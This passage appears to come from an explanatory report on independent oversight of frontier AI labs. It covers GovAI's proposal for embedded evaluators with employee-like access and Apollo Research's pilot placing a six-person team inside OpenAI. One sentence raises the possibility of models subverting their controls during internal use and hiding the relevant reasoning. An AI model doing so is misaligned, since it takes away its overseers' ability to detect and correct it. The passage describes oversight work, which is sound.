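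An outsider needs a lot of access to check any of this. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can continuously assess how internal agents are monitored and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a first attempt, now under way, in which a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine, among other things, whether models subvert their controls during internal use and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. OpenAI has agreed to let the team publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to learn which parts of the monitoring the team could not examine.
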